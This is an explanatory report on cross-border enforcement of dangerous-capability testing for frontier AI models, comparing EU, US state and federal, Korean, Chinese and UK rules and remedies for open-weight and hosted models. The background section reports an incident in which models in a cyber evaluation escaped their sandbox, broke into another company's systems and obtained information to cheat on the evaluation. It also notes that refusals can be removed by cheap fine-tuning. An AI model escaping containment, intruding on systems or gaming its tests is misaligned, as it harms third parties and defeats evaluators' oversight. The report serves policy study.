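# Enforcing AI model tests across borders, and what can be done when a model fails

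## Background: dangerous-capability tests, model weights and the reach of law

A dangerous-capability test evaluates whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a hospital's network or growing a lethal virus. Governments want such tests mainly for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) are government bodies that test models. Developers also test their own models, and some laws now require them to assess severe risks.

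Many frontier models come from companies outside the country that wants them tested. Some of those companies also publish the finished model for anyone to download, and nobody can then take it back. A government in this position has to work out whether it can require a foreign developer to have its model tested, and what it can still do if the model fails.

### What a dangerous-capability test measures

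*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the quantity of interest as how much closer the model brings a particular actor to a specified harm. The evaluator has to define the harm and the actor first, then work out what that actor already has (money, training, a laboratory, access to a target) and which missing piece the model supplies. The same model may give a novice and a state weapons programme very different amounts of help.

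*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, had set a similar condition. Under its definition, a capability is dangerous only if access to the model raises the risk of harm significantly above what it would be without that access. This is awkward for regulators because the baseline moves. Once anyone can download a model with a certain capability, the next model with the same capability adds little risk by this measure, even if it would have looked alarming a year earlier.

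In a typical cyber test, the evaluator gives the model a hacking task in a closed practice environment and records whether it finishes without human help. The model's score is the length of the longest task it can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to a May 2026 UK AISI report cited by CSIS, this length had been doubling every few months. Practice environments cannot fully reproduce real networks, so these scores are only indirect evidence about real attacks. An accident provided more direct evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cyber evaluations had escaped their isolated environment. They exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

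In biology, a test result is further from actual harm, because somebody still has to do the laboratory work. In one study that CSIS cites, nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for viral recovery (obtaining live virus in the laboratory) as people with only the internet. A different trial put 153 participants in a laboratory and found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage task. The two findings are compatible, since writing a procedure is easier than carrying it out. But the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and a null result from a group that size does not exclude a modest effect. An official who receives a biology result needs to know whether the evaluators measured text or laboratory work.

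For a result to matter in law, something has to follow from it. A threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a stated action is due. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a scale with four levels:

- If the assessment finds severe risk extremely unlikely, the developer may release the model without extra restrictions.
- If it finds no severe risk but leaves notable uncertainty, the developer monitors the model for a period, perhaps 12 months, and keeps it away from high-risk parties.
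- If some uses are severely dangerous and others safe, the developer adds strong protections. The paper's example is an assistant that can help generate vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape vaccine-induced immunity.
- If the developer cannot reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it does not release the model, protects it from theft and considers deleting it.

### Why capability and safeguards need separate tests

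If a model declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, the evaluator learns very little about what it could explain if it did not refuse. Safeguards are measures that stop a model's capabilities from being misused. They include trained refusals, filters that scan requests and answers, and checks on who the user is. A test that leaves all of these running measures the capability and the safeguards together, so a reassuring result could mean either that the model lacks the capability or that the safeguards worked.

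For this reason evaluators ask what the model can do when its safeguards are off or the tester has bypassed them, and how much effort bypassing them takes. Anderljung and colleagues similarly wanted one assessment of dangerous capabilities and another of controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its developer or user intends. Controllability includes whether the model refuses harmful requests and withstands deliberate attempts to trick it. They also wanted a rigorous assessment of any safeguards that a developer relies on to make a dangerous model fit for release.

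A finding of low capability may become outdated, because new prompting methods, further training and better tools can all make a model more capable after its release. A finding of strong safeguards holds only while the safeguards stay in place, which depends on who has the model.

### Weights, and what a developer gives up by publishing them

An AI model of this kind consists largely of its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars. Running a finished model costs vastly less, so far more people can afford to misuse such a model than to build one.

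With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights, and customers use the model through servers that the developer or a partner controls. The developer can therefore watch for signs of misuse, close the accounts of suspicious users and refuse to let customers retrain the model for certain purposes. If somebody finds a way past the safeguards, the developer can repair them for all users at once, and in the worst case it can return to an older version or switch the model off. Switching it off can harm people who have come to depend on it, so the 2023 paper advised against uses in which a sudden shutdown would be dangerous.

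An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, run and modify. Such models are often called "open source", but that term implies that the training data and code are public too, and developers often keep those back. Publishing the weights lets outside researchers study large models and makes the technology cheaper. But in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) describe it as a release with "no undo button", because people can copy and pass on the files indefinitely.

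Product law distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply, from recall, which also takes products already supplied out of use. The developer of an open-weight model can withdraw it from its own download page but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Intermediaries, the companies between developer and user such as download sites, cloud providers and app stores, also have some power to limit access. Hugging Face, the company in the July 2026 incident, is also the central download site for open models, and in mid-2025 it offered more than 200,000 models for generating text. Removing a model there makes it harder to find but does not affect existing copies.

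Safeguards are also unreliable once a model's weights are released. Filters and user checks run on the developer's servers, so they don't cover copies of the model run elsewhere. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning (training the model a little further on new data), which Özcan and colleagues report takes minimal cost and effort. Users can also weaken the refusals by accident when they adapt a model for a harmless purpose, and standard evaluations often miss the change. Licence terms are a weak substitute. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, but they were allegedly still used for Chinese military purposes. Plans for an open-weight model should therefore be based on its capability results.

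A hosted model can also become an open one without its developer's consent. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. Anderljung and colleagues recount that within a week users had posted the files on several websites, in breach of the terms. Thieves could also steal and post the weights of a model that its developer has never released.

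### Reach on paper and reach in practice

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of jurisdiction that bear on whom a state can oblige to test a model. Jurisdiction to prescribe concerns whom a law claims to bind, which this report calls reach on paper. Jurisdiction to enforce concerns whom the state can compel because their people, assets, customers or servers are within its power, which this report calls reach in practice.

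A state's power to make laws extends much further than its power to enforce them. As the legal scholar Cedric Ryngaert explains in *International jurisdiction law*, states may legislate for some conduct abroad if they have a recognised ground, such as the nationality of the person who acts or a threat to the state's own security. They can also attach conditions to what enters their territory. The European Union did this with data protection by requiring foreign companies that want access to its market to follow its rules. This affected business practice worldwide, which scholars call the "Brussels Effect". However, a state can generally enforce its laws only on its own territory, and may need the cooperation of other states to enforce them elsewhere.

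A law can cover a foreign company and still be hard to enforce against it, as a dispute over the website 4chan shows. The UK's Online Safety Act covers any company that provides an online service to people in the country, wherever the company is based. 4chan is an American internet forum with no presence in Britain. Ofcom, the British regulator, fined it £450,000 for having no age checks to keep children from pornography, and another £50,000 and £20,000 for two other breaches, according to Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026). Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines* reports that 4chan refused to pay. 4chan had also sued Ofcom in Washington, and the court dismissed the suit in September 2026. But the judge thought a British judgment would most likely have to go through the American courts, where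 4chan could then defend itself, according to The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*.

Like 4chan, most providers fined under Britain's Online Safety Act have not paid. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a parliamentary committee, counts 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total. Two providers have paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of that sum. These figures probably overstate the difficulty of collecting fines from AI developers, since Ofcom's early cases were mostly against small services based overseas, and it expects larger firms to pay more readily. Big technology companies typically have assets in Britain that bailiffs can seize. Fines would therefore be easier to collect from a frontier developer with a London office and British customers than from one with neither,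 which would be in much the same position as 4chan.

When a foreign company continues to break the rules, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to stop dealing with the site, and internet providers to block it within the UK. Neither the regulator nor the court can shut a site down globally, according to Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026). A national block may be enough for age checks, because the law aims to protect people in Britain from what they would see on the site. It achieves less against dangerous capabilities. Somebody who uses a model to attack a British hospital can do so from a country where the model is still available, and blocking a download site does not affect files that people have already saved.

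### The four cases

A government's options after a model fails a dangerous-capability test depend mostly on whether it can in practice enforce its laws against the developer and whether the developer has published the model's weights.

| Developer | Weights | Remedies open to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Within practical reach | Held by the developer | Order the developer to restrict, repair or withdraw the model, and fine it if it refuses |
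| Within practical reach | Published | Before release, delay or change it; afterwards, penalise the developer and stop further supply, without recall |
| Beyond practical reach | Held by the developer | Restrict local access through intermediaries; press the developer or its government to act |
| Beyond practical reach | Published | Restrict supply through local intermediaries, prepare defences and negotiate with the developer's government |

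The rows describe what is physically and legally possible, but a particular authority may lack the statutory power to use a remedy that is available in principle. Practical reach is also a matter of degree. A developer with no office in a country may still want customers there, and the prospect of losing them gives a regulator some leverage.

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues recommended safety standards for frontier AI, reporting duties for developers and enforcement powers, which could extend to requiring a licence to release the most capable models. They acknowledged that their discussion applied most directly to the United States. It also relied in part on the assumption that highly capable models would continue to need large resources, which would leave a regulator with "a handful" of developers to supervise rather than millions. A dangerous model could be recalled only if its weights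 had stayed private. They discussed open release at length and suggested that developers withhold the weights of potentially dangerous models until they could show that release was safe. They also worried that companies would move to countries with laxer rules, but thought a state could limit this by regulating the models its residents use, since companies would still want to sell there.

Strong open-weight models from China have since weakened the assumption that frontier models come from a few companies that host their models and are within regulators' reach. Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model comparable to one that OpenAI kept closed. American developers then moved ahead again, but within months DeepSeek had nearly caught up with an updated model. Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, is a more recent example. The open-weight lag is the time between a capability's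 first appearance in a hosted model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that put this lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, but the estimate is now too old to use as a current figure. It may still be true that only a few organisations can train a frontier model, but some of them now publish their weights and are beyond the practical reach of Western regulators. Losing access to a market is also a weaker threat to a developer that gives its model away.

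## Which developers the testing laws bind, and what they require after a bad result

Several laws already bind foreign developers of frontier models on paper, but they cover different models, and few specify what must happen after a bad test result. The table compares these laws as of December 2026. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the individual calculations in a training run. Lawmakers use the total as a rough guide to how capable a model is likely to be.

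| Law | What triggers the duty | How it reaches a foreign developer | Testing or disclosure | What must follow a bad result | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | Supplying the model in the EU; the developer must appoint a representative there | Testing, including adversarial testing | Developer must mitigate the risk; Commission can order restriction, withdrawal or recall | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
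| California SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP; fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | No exemption for foreign developers, but courts need a link with California | Disclosure of the developer's own assessments | Whatever the developer's published framework provides | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | As in California | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
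| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, under a structure similar to California's | Courts need a link with Illinois | Disclosure plus a compulsory outside audit | Mitigation by the developer; no shutdown duty | Figure to be checked in the enrolled Act |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP, plus further conditions | Conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market | Risk assessment, with results sent to the ministry | Developer must mitigate; ministry can order correction or suspension | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
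| China's pre-release filing | A public AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people | Offering the service to the public in China | Security assessment and filing | Provider must correct the service before it can complete the filing | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws |
| UK | No frontier statute, and no government bill by September 2026 | By agreement only | Voluntary testing by UK AISI | Left to the developer | None |
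| US federal level | Voluntary review of closed models | By agreement only | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Left to the developer | None |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026, finds that their methods are quite similar. A developer writes a safety framework, publishes at least part of it, assesses its models for dangerous capabilities and takes measures against the risks it finds. The documents differ on which models and harms they cover. The American bills focus on catastrophes, with thresholds of 50 to 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The EU also counts large-scale manipulation, disruption of infrastructure and violations of rights, so a test result could matter under EU law but not under California's.

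### The EU: supplying a model on the market

Article 2 of the AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the provider charges for it. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a provider can do this by selling access to a hosted model or by publishing the weights for download. The Act therefore formally covers a Chinese company that posts its weights on a public download site, even if the company has no European customers.

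A developer might try to avoid this by excluding Europe from its licence. The guidelines accept a clear exclusion, but treat whoever builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU as the model's provider. The responsible party in Europe may then be a small software firm that knows little about how the model was trained and cannot retrain it.

The duty to test applies only to models with "systemic risk". Article 51 defines these as models whose capabilities are at or near the most advanced level, and the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that the model will reach it. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission may reject the argument.

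The Commission can also designate a model below the presumption's threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, benchmark results and how widely people use it. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. The power to designate matters a good deal for foreign models that are cheap to train, and no American state law in the table gives a regulator a comparable power.

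Article 53 sets lighter duties for all general-purpose models. The developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. An open-source developer is exempt from the first two duties, and from appointing a European representative, if its licence lets people use, change and redistribute the model freely and it publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, so a developer that publishes the weights of a frontier model must still test it.

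The representative required by Article 54 must be established in the EU and hold a written mandate before the model goes on the market. It checks and keeps the documentation, and responds to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. The Commission therefore has a contact in the EU who can supply documents, but the representative cannot repair a model itself.

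Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. CSIS notes that the Act does not require an outside evaluator, and whether to require one was controversial in Europe as well as in the American states.

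Under Article 111(3) of the EU AI Act, a developer that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's guidelines treat further training by the same developer as part of the same model's life, so a developer could argue that the 2027 deadline also applies to a 2026 update of a model from early 2025.

### A worked example: Kimi K2

An official can estimate a model's training compute from two numbers:

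training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text the developer trains it on. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the weights, which gives the factor of six.

Only the active parameters count. Many recent models contain a large number of specialised parts and use a few of them for each token. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters in total but uses about 32 billion at a time. Moonshot reported training it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore:

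6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about 30% of the EU's presumption threshold and 3% of California's. Someone who mistakenly used the total parameter count would get 9.3 × 10²⁵, more than nine times the EU threshold, and wrongly conclude that Moonshot had to notify the Commission.

The estimate leaves out training after the main run and the computing used to generate artificial training data, both of which the Commission's guidelines count. Including them could change the result for a borderline model. For Kimi K2, they would have to use more than twice as much computing as the main run to bring the total to 10²⁵. Moonshot could also have reached that figure by training the same model on about 52 trillion tokens.

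Kimi K2 was therefore subject at most to the ordinary duties, and its release date gives Moonshot until August 2027 to meet them. The Commission could still designate it as having systemic risk, but would first need evidence of what it can do, so somebody would have to evaluate the model before the law required Moonshot to. Kimi K2 is now an old model, and its successors may well have used more computing power. The same calculation works for them if their developers publish the two numbers.

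### Models that a developer uses only in-house

According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a research model that the company used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that companies cannot assume that an unreleased model falls outside the AI Act.

The EU AI Act can be read as either covering or exempting models that a company uses only internally. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 fall on providers, and a model's provider is normally whoever places it on the market. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, exempts a company's own model only if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if the use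 does not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial service, or produces the training data for its successor, may not meet the first condition.

The argument that EU law applies to a developer outside Europe is even weaker if neither the model nor anything that depends on it is sold in the EU. California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. It requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

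### State laws in the US

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large frontier developers, those whose annual revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeds $500 million, must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk and what they do about the results. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their assessments and of any part outside evaluators played. The civil penalty applies only to large developers.

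New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. The amended act still sets a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours. Both legislatures considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped it. According to CSIS, California added the requirement to its bill in July 2025 but left it out of the final text, and a similar requirement in New York met fierce opposition. Both laws only require a developer to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator. Illinois's SB 315 has a similar structure but requires outside audits.

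None of these laws exempts a developer for being foreign, but a state court can hear a case only if the defendant has a sufficient connection to the state. Selling subscriptions to Californians probably creates that connection. It is less clear whether posting free model weights on a website does, and a developer abroad would have good reason to contest the court's jurisdiction.

The revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance, but it also excludes some serious foreign laboratories. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, reported 2024 revenue of roughly $43 million and $30 million in the prospectuses for their Hong Kong listings. Both have grown since, but each would need more than ten times its 2024 revenue to count as a large frontier developer. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, has group revenue of well over $100 billion, so only the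 compute threshold could exempt it from the most extensive duties.

Revenue is a particularly poor measure for developers of open-weight models, because people can use such a model widely without paying its developer. But lowering the revenue threshold alone would achieve little. A model of Kimi K2's size falls below the compute threshold by a factor of more than thirty, so its developer's revenue makes no difference.

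### South Korea, China and the UK

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Its safety duties cover systems that reach 10²⁶ FLOP and also meet conditions in the government's decree about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and report the results to the science ministry. Foreign companies above certain levels of revenue or Korean use must also appoint a local representative. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, which is very little for a frontier developer, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines.

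China's requirement depends on the service and its audience, with no compute threshold. The Interim Measures of 2023 cover generative AI services offered to the public in China, including services from abroad. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities, as *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) describes. The requirement does not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so a Chinese developer that serves only foreign users could in principle avoid it.

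In Britain, UK AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. It can publish its findings, but no frontier AI statute requires a developer to give it access or to change a model after a bad result.

### Voluntary review by the US government

CAISI's testing also depends on agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to carvao. Its testers also try to bypass safeguards, and in earlier work with OpenAI and Anthropic they found vulnerabilities that the companies later fixed. None of the five companies is Chinese, and all of them sell to the US government or hope to.

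The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, added a second route a month later. It told agencies to develop a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order addresses only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help with biological weapons but was poor at hacking would not qualify. It also rules out using these provisions to require a licence or approval for new models.

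The White House finalised its framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders know of its contents through people briefed at meetings with the industry. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model and log who used it. The framework excludes open models and disclaims any restriction on them once released.

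*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. It may not last, since officials told companies that they were considering extending the programme to open-weight models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). An extension would do little about Chinese developers, however. The programme gives companies a way to stay on good terms with the government, and a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) thought China did not care about that. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a Washington lobbying firm, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

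The White House Accord, which President Trump and the heads of leading American AI companies signed at the end of September, is also voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams that carry out the controls. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that by early December they had committed to setting up the teams and hiring the auditors by the end of the year, and wanted the committee to meet by 31 January 2027. The accord may improve testing at the companies that signed it, but foreign developers have made no promises under it.

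### Bills in Congress

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December 2026, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The most detailed proposal on testing is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It grew out of their broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state AI rules for three years. The new bill centers on audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

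The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Obernolte introduced it, covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That wording could include a foreign laboratory whose model Americans use. The bill also counts making a model available for copying as deployment, and treats releasing its weights as a change that calls for a new risk assessment if the change is significant enough. It therefore covers open-weight models, which the White House programme does not.

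Two financial tests determine how much a developer has to do:

- A large frontier developer has had revenue of more than $50 million over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for an independent audit of its compliance every year.
- A very large one has had revenue of more than $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion over the same period. A government-licensed assessor would also judge whether its measures against catastrophic risk are adequate.

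The first revenue test is far lower than California's $500 million a year and would catch more small companies. The spending test narrows coverage, because a laboratory that trains good models cheaply could exceed the revenue threshold but have spent well under $1 billion.

The compute threshold has a similar weakness. The Commerce Department would review it at least every two years and take account of improvements in efficiency, but the bill only lets the department raise it. If developers learned to produce the same dangerous capability with a tenth of the computing power, the department would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold. A designation power like the EU's would avoid this problem.

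The bill's definition of catastrophic risk partly prevents earlier model releases from shifting the baseline for later ones. It excludes information only if people can already get it in similar form from a source other than an AI model, so an earlier open-weight model with the same knowledge would not trigger the exclusion. A developer could still try to cite the earlier model under another clause, which counts help with weapons only if it "is not publicly available".

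A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down AI systems after serious incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the bill would cover only systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. If an operator offers the system to others, it must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

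Cheaply trained open-weight models would fall well short of both. DeepSeek estimated that the computing for its V3 model's final training run cost about $5.6 million, and V3 used slightly more compute than Kimi K2 by the formula above. A developer that gives its weights away may also earn very little from them.

Neither bill had become law by early December, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Obernolte still hoped to get the summer's AI bill through the House by then, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The version Vedomosti describes would write CAISI into law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, but its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, also wanted a vote before the term ended.

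The dispute over the FRONTIER Act is mainly about how far it should limit state law. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full revised text was still unavailable. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. Her revised version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

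Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which improves the chances of a federal law that sets minimum requirements and lets states go further. Industry groups still want one national standard. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to the three-year limit on state action, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith). The state laws still apply for now. The main federal attempts to override them over the past year came from the executive branch, and none was a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out.

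### Which laws set a pass mark

Of the regimes in the table, only China's has a numerical pass mark, and it does not measure dangerous capabilities. A 2024 technical standard for the security assessment, TC260-003, requires a model to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, and to refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse. The standard mainly covers prohibited content, including political content, discrimination and infringements of people's rights. A model could pass because it refuses reliably, even if it would be dangerous without those refusals. China's authorities can keep a public service closed until it passes, but another government could not use the score to judge whether the underlying weights are safe to publish.

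Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer to mitigate systemic risk but sets no score that a model must meet. A voluntary Code of Practice describes the procedure. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to decide in advance which levels of risk they will accept and, if a model exceeds them, not to proceed until they have reduced the risk. The Commission does not have to accept a developer's judgement, and can order measures when an evaluation gives rise to serious and substantiated concern. This approach is more adaptable than a fixed score, which new testing methods could soon make obsolete. But the Commission has to make a separate case for each model, and the developer may have published the weights by then.

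California's SB 53 lets each developer set its own threshold for unacceptable risk. The developer must publish a framework explaining which capabilities it would regard as potentially catastrophic and how it uses test results in deciding whether to release a model. Ignoring the published framework is a violation, but the developer may revise it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company whose model exceeds the threshold can therefore raise the threshold. Having to explain the change publicly may restrain a company with customers and a reputation in the United States, but a laboratory abroad could publish a vague framework from the start.

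American legislators have considered stricter rules. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments removed that ban. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS finds no shutdown requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York, and concludes that the more modest bills became law because they were closer to what companies already did.

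The FRONTIER Act comes somewhat closer to a public standard. It defines mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This leaves a great deal to the assessor's judgement, who would have to weigh faster drug research, for example, against a small chance of many deaths. To encourage care, the bill takes away an assessor's licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected. The assessor keeps its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Under the required framework, the developer still reviews its test results and decides whether to deploy the model.

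In the federal voluntary programme, a model that crosses the classified benchmark only becomes eligible for government review. The executive order sets no consequences for what the reviewers find. The government can act under other powers. In June 2026 it used an export directive, which does not require a failed test, to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

Even the Kill Switch Act would not make a bad test result a ground for shutdown. It covers only incidents that occur outside red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) and other structured tests, and only systems that a company offers to others. Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not have covered that attack, which began inside an evaluation and involved an unreleased model.

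## Making a developer abroad comply

The EU has the most complete procedure for enforcing a testing requirement against a foreign developer. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself, ask the developer to change or recall it, and impose fines. By early December, it was publicly known to have used only the power to request information. The penalty for refusing at any stage is a fine, so the procedure works best against developers with money or customers in Europe.

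| Step | What the Commission can do | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Ask for test results and other documents | Fine it, or move on to an evaluation |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, with access up to the weights | Fine it |
| Measures (Article 93) | Request mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Fine it |
| Fine (Article 101) | Fine the developer for a breach or a refusal | Have national authorities seize assets in the EU |

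The European Commission normally begins with informal talks. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where talks are not enough.

### Requests for information

Article 91 lets the Commission ask for the documents that developers must keep under the Act, and for anything else it needs to check their compliance. For a model with systemic risk, this includes the results of dangerous-capability tests. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for misleading answers. The developer or its EU representative must reply. Lawyers may answer for the developer, which remains responsible for what they write.

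If the developer does not reply, the Commission can fine it under Article 101, up to the same maximum as for breaking the Act's main duties. Only the developer is liable, so the Commission cannot collect the fine from the representative. Silence also gives the Commission a reason to evaluate the model, since Article 92 allows this when the information it has gathered is insufficient.

It is somewhat unclear whether developers must answer every request for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that, for certain AI systems, the AI Office can send either a "simple" request, which the recipient may ignore, or a formal decision. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models, and Mondaq concludes that a model developer risks a fine by not answering. But the first letters to model developers were titled "Simple request for information",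 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A developer fined for ignoring one could argue that it thought a reply was optional. The Commission could avoid this argument by stating in each request that an answer is required.

Chinese developers may have another reason to refuse. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether the AI Office counts as such a body, but a developer could cite the law, and the Chinese government could withhold approval.

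### The first requests, August 2026

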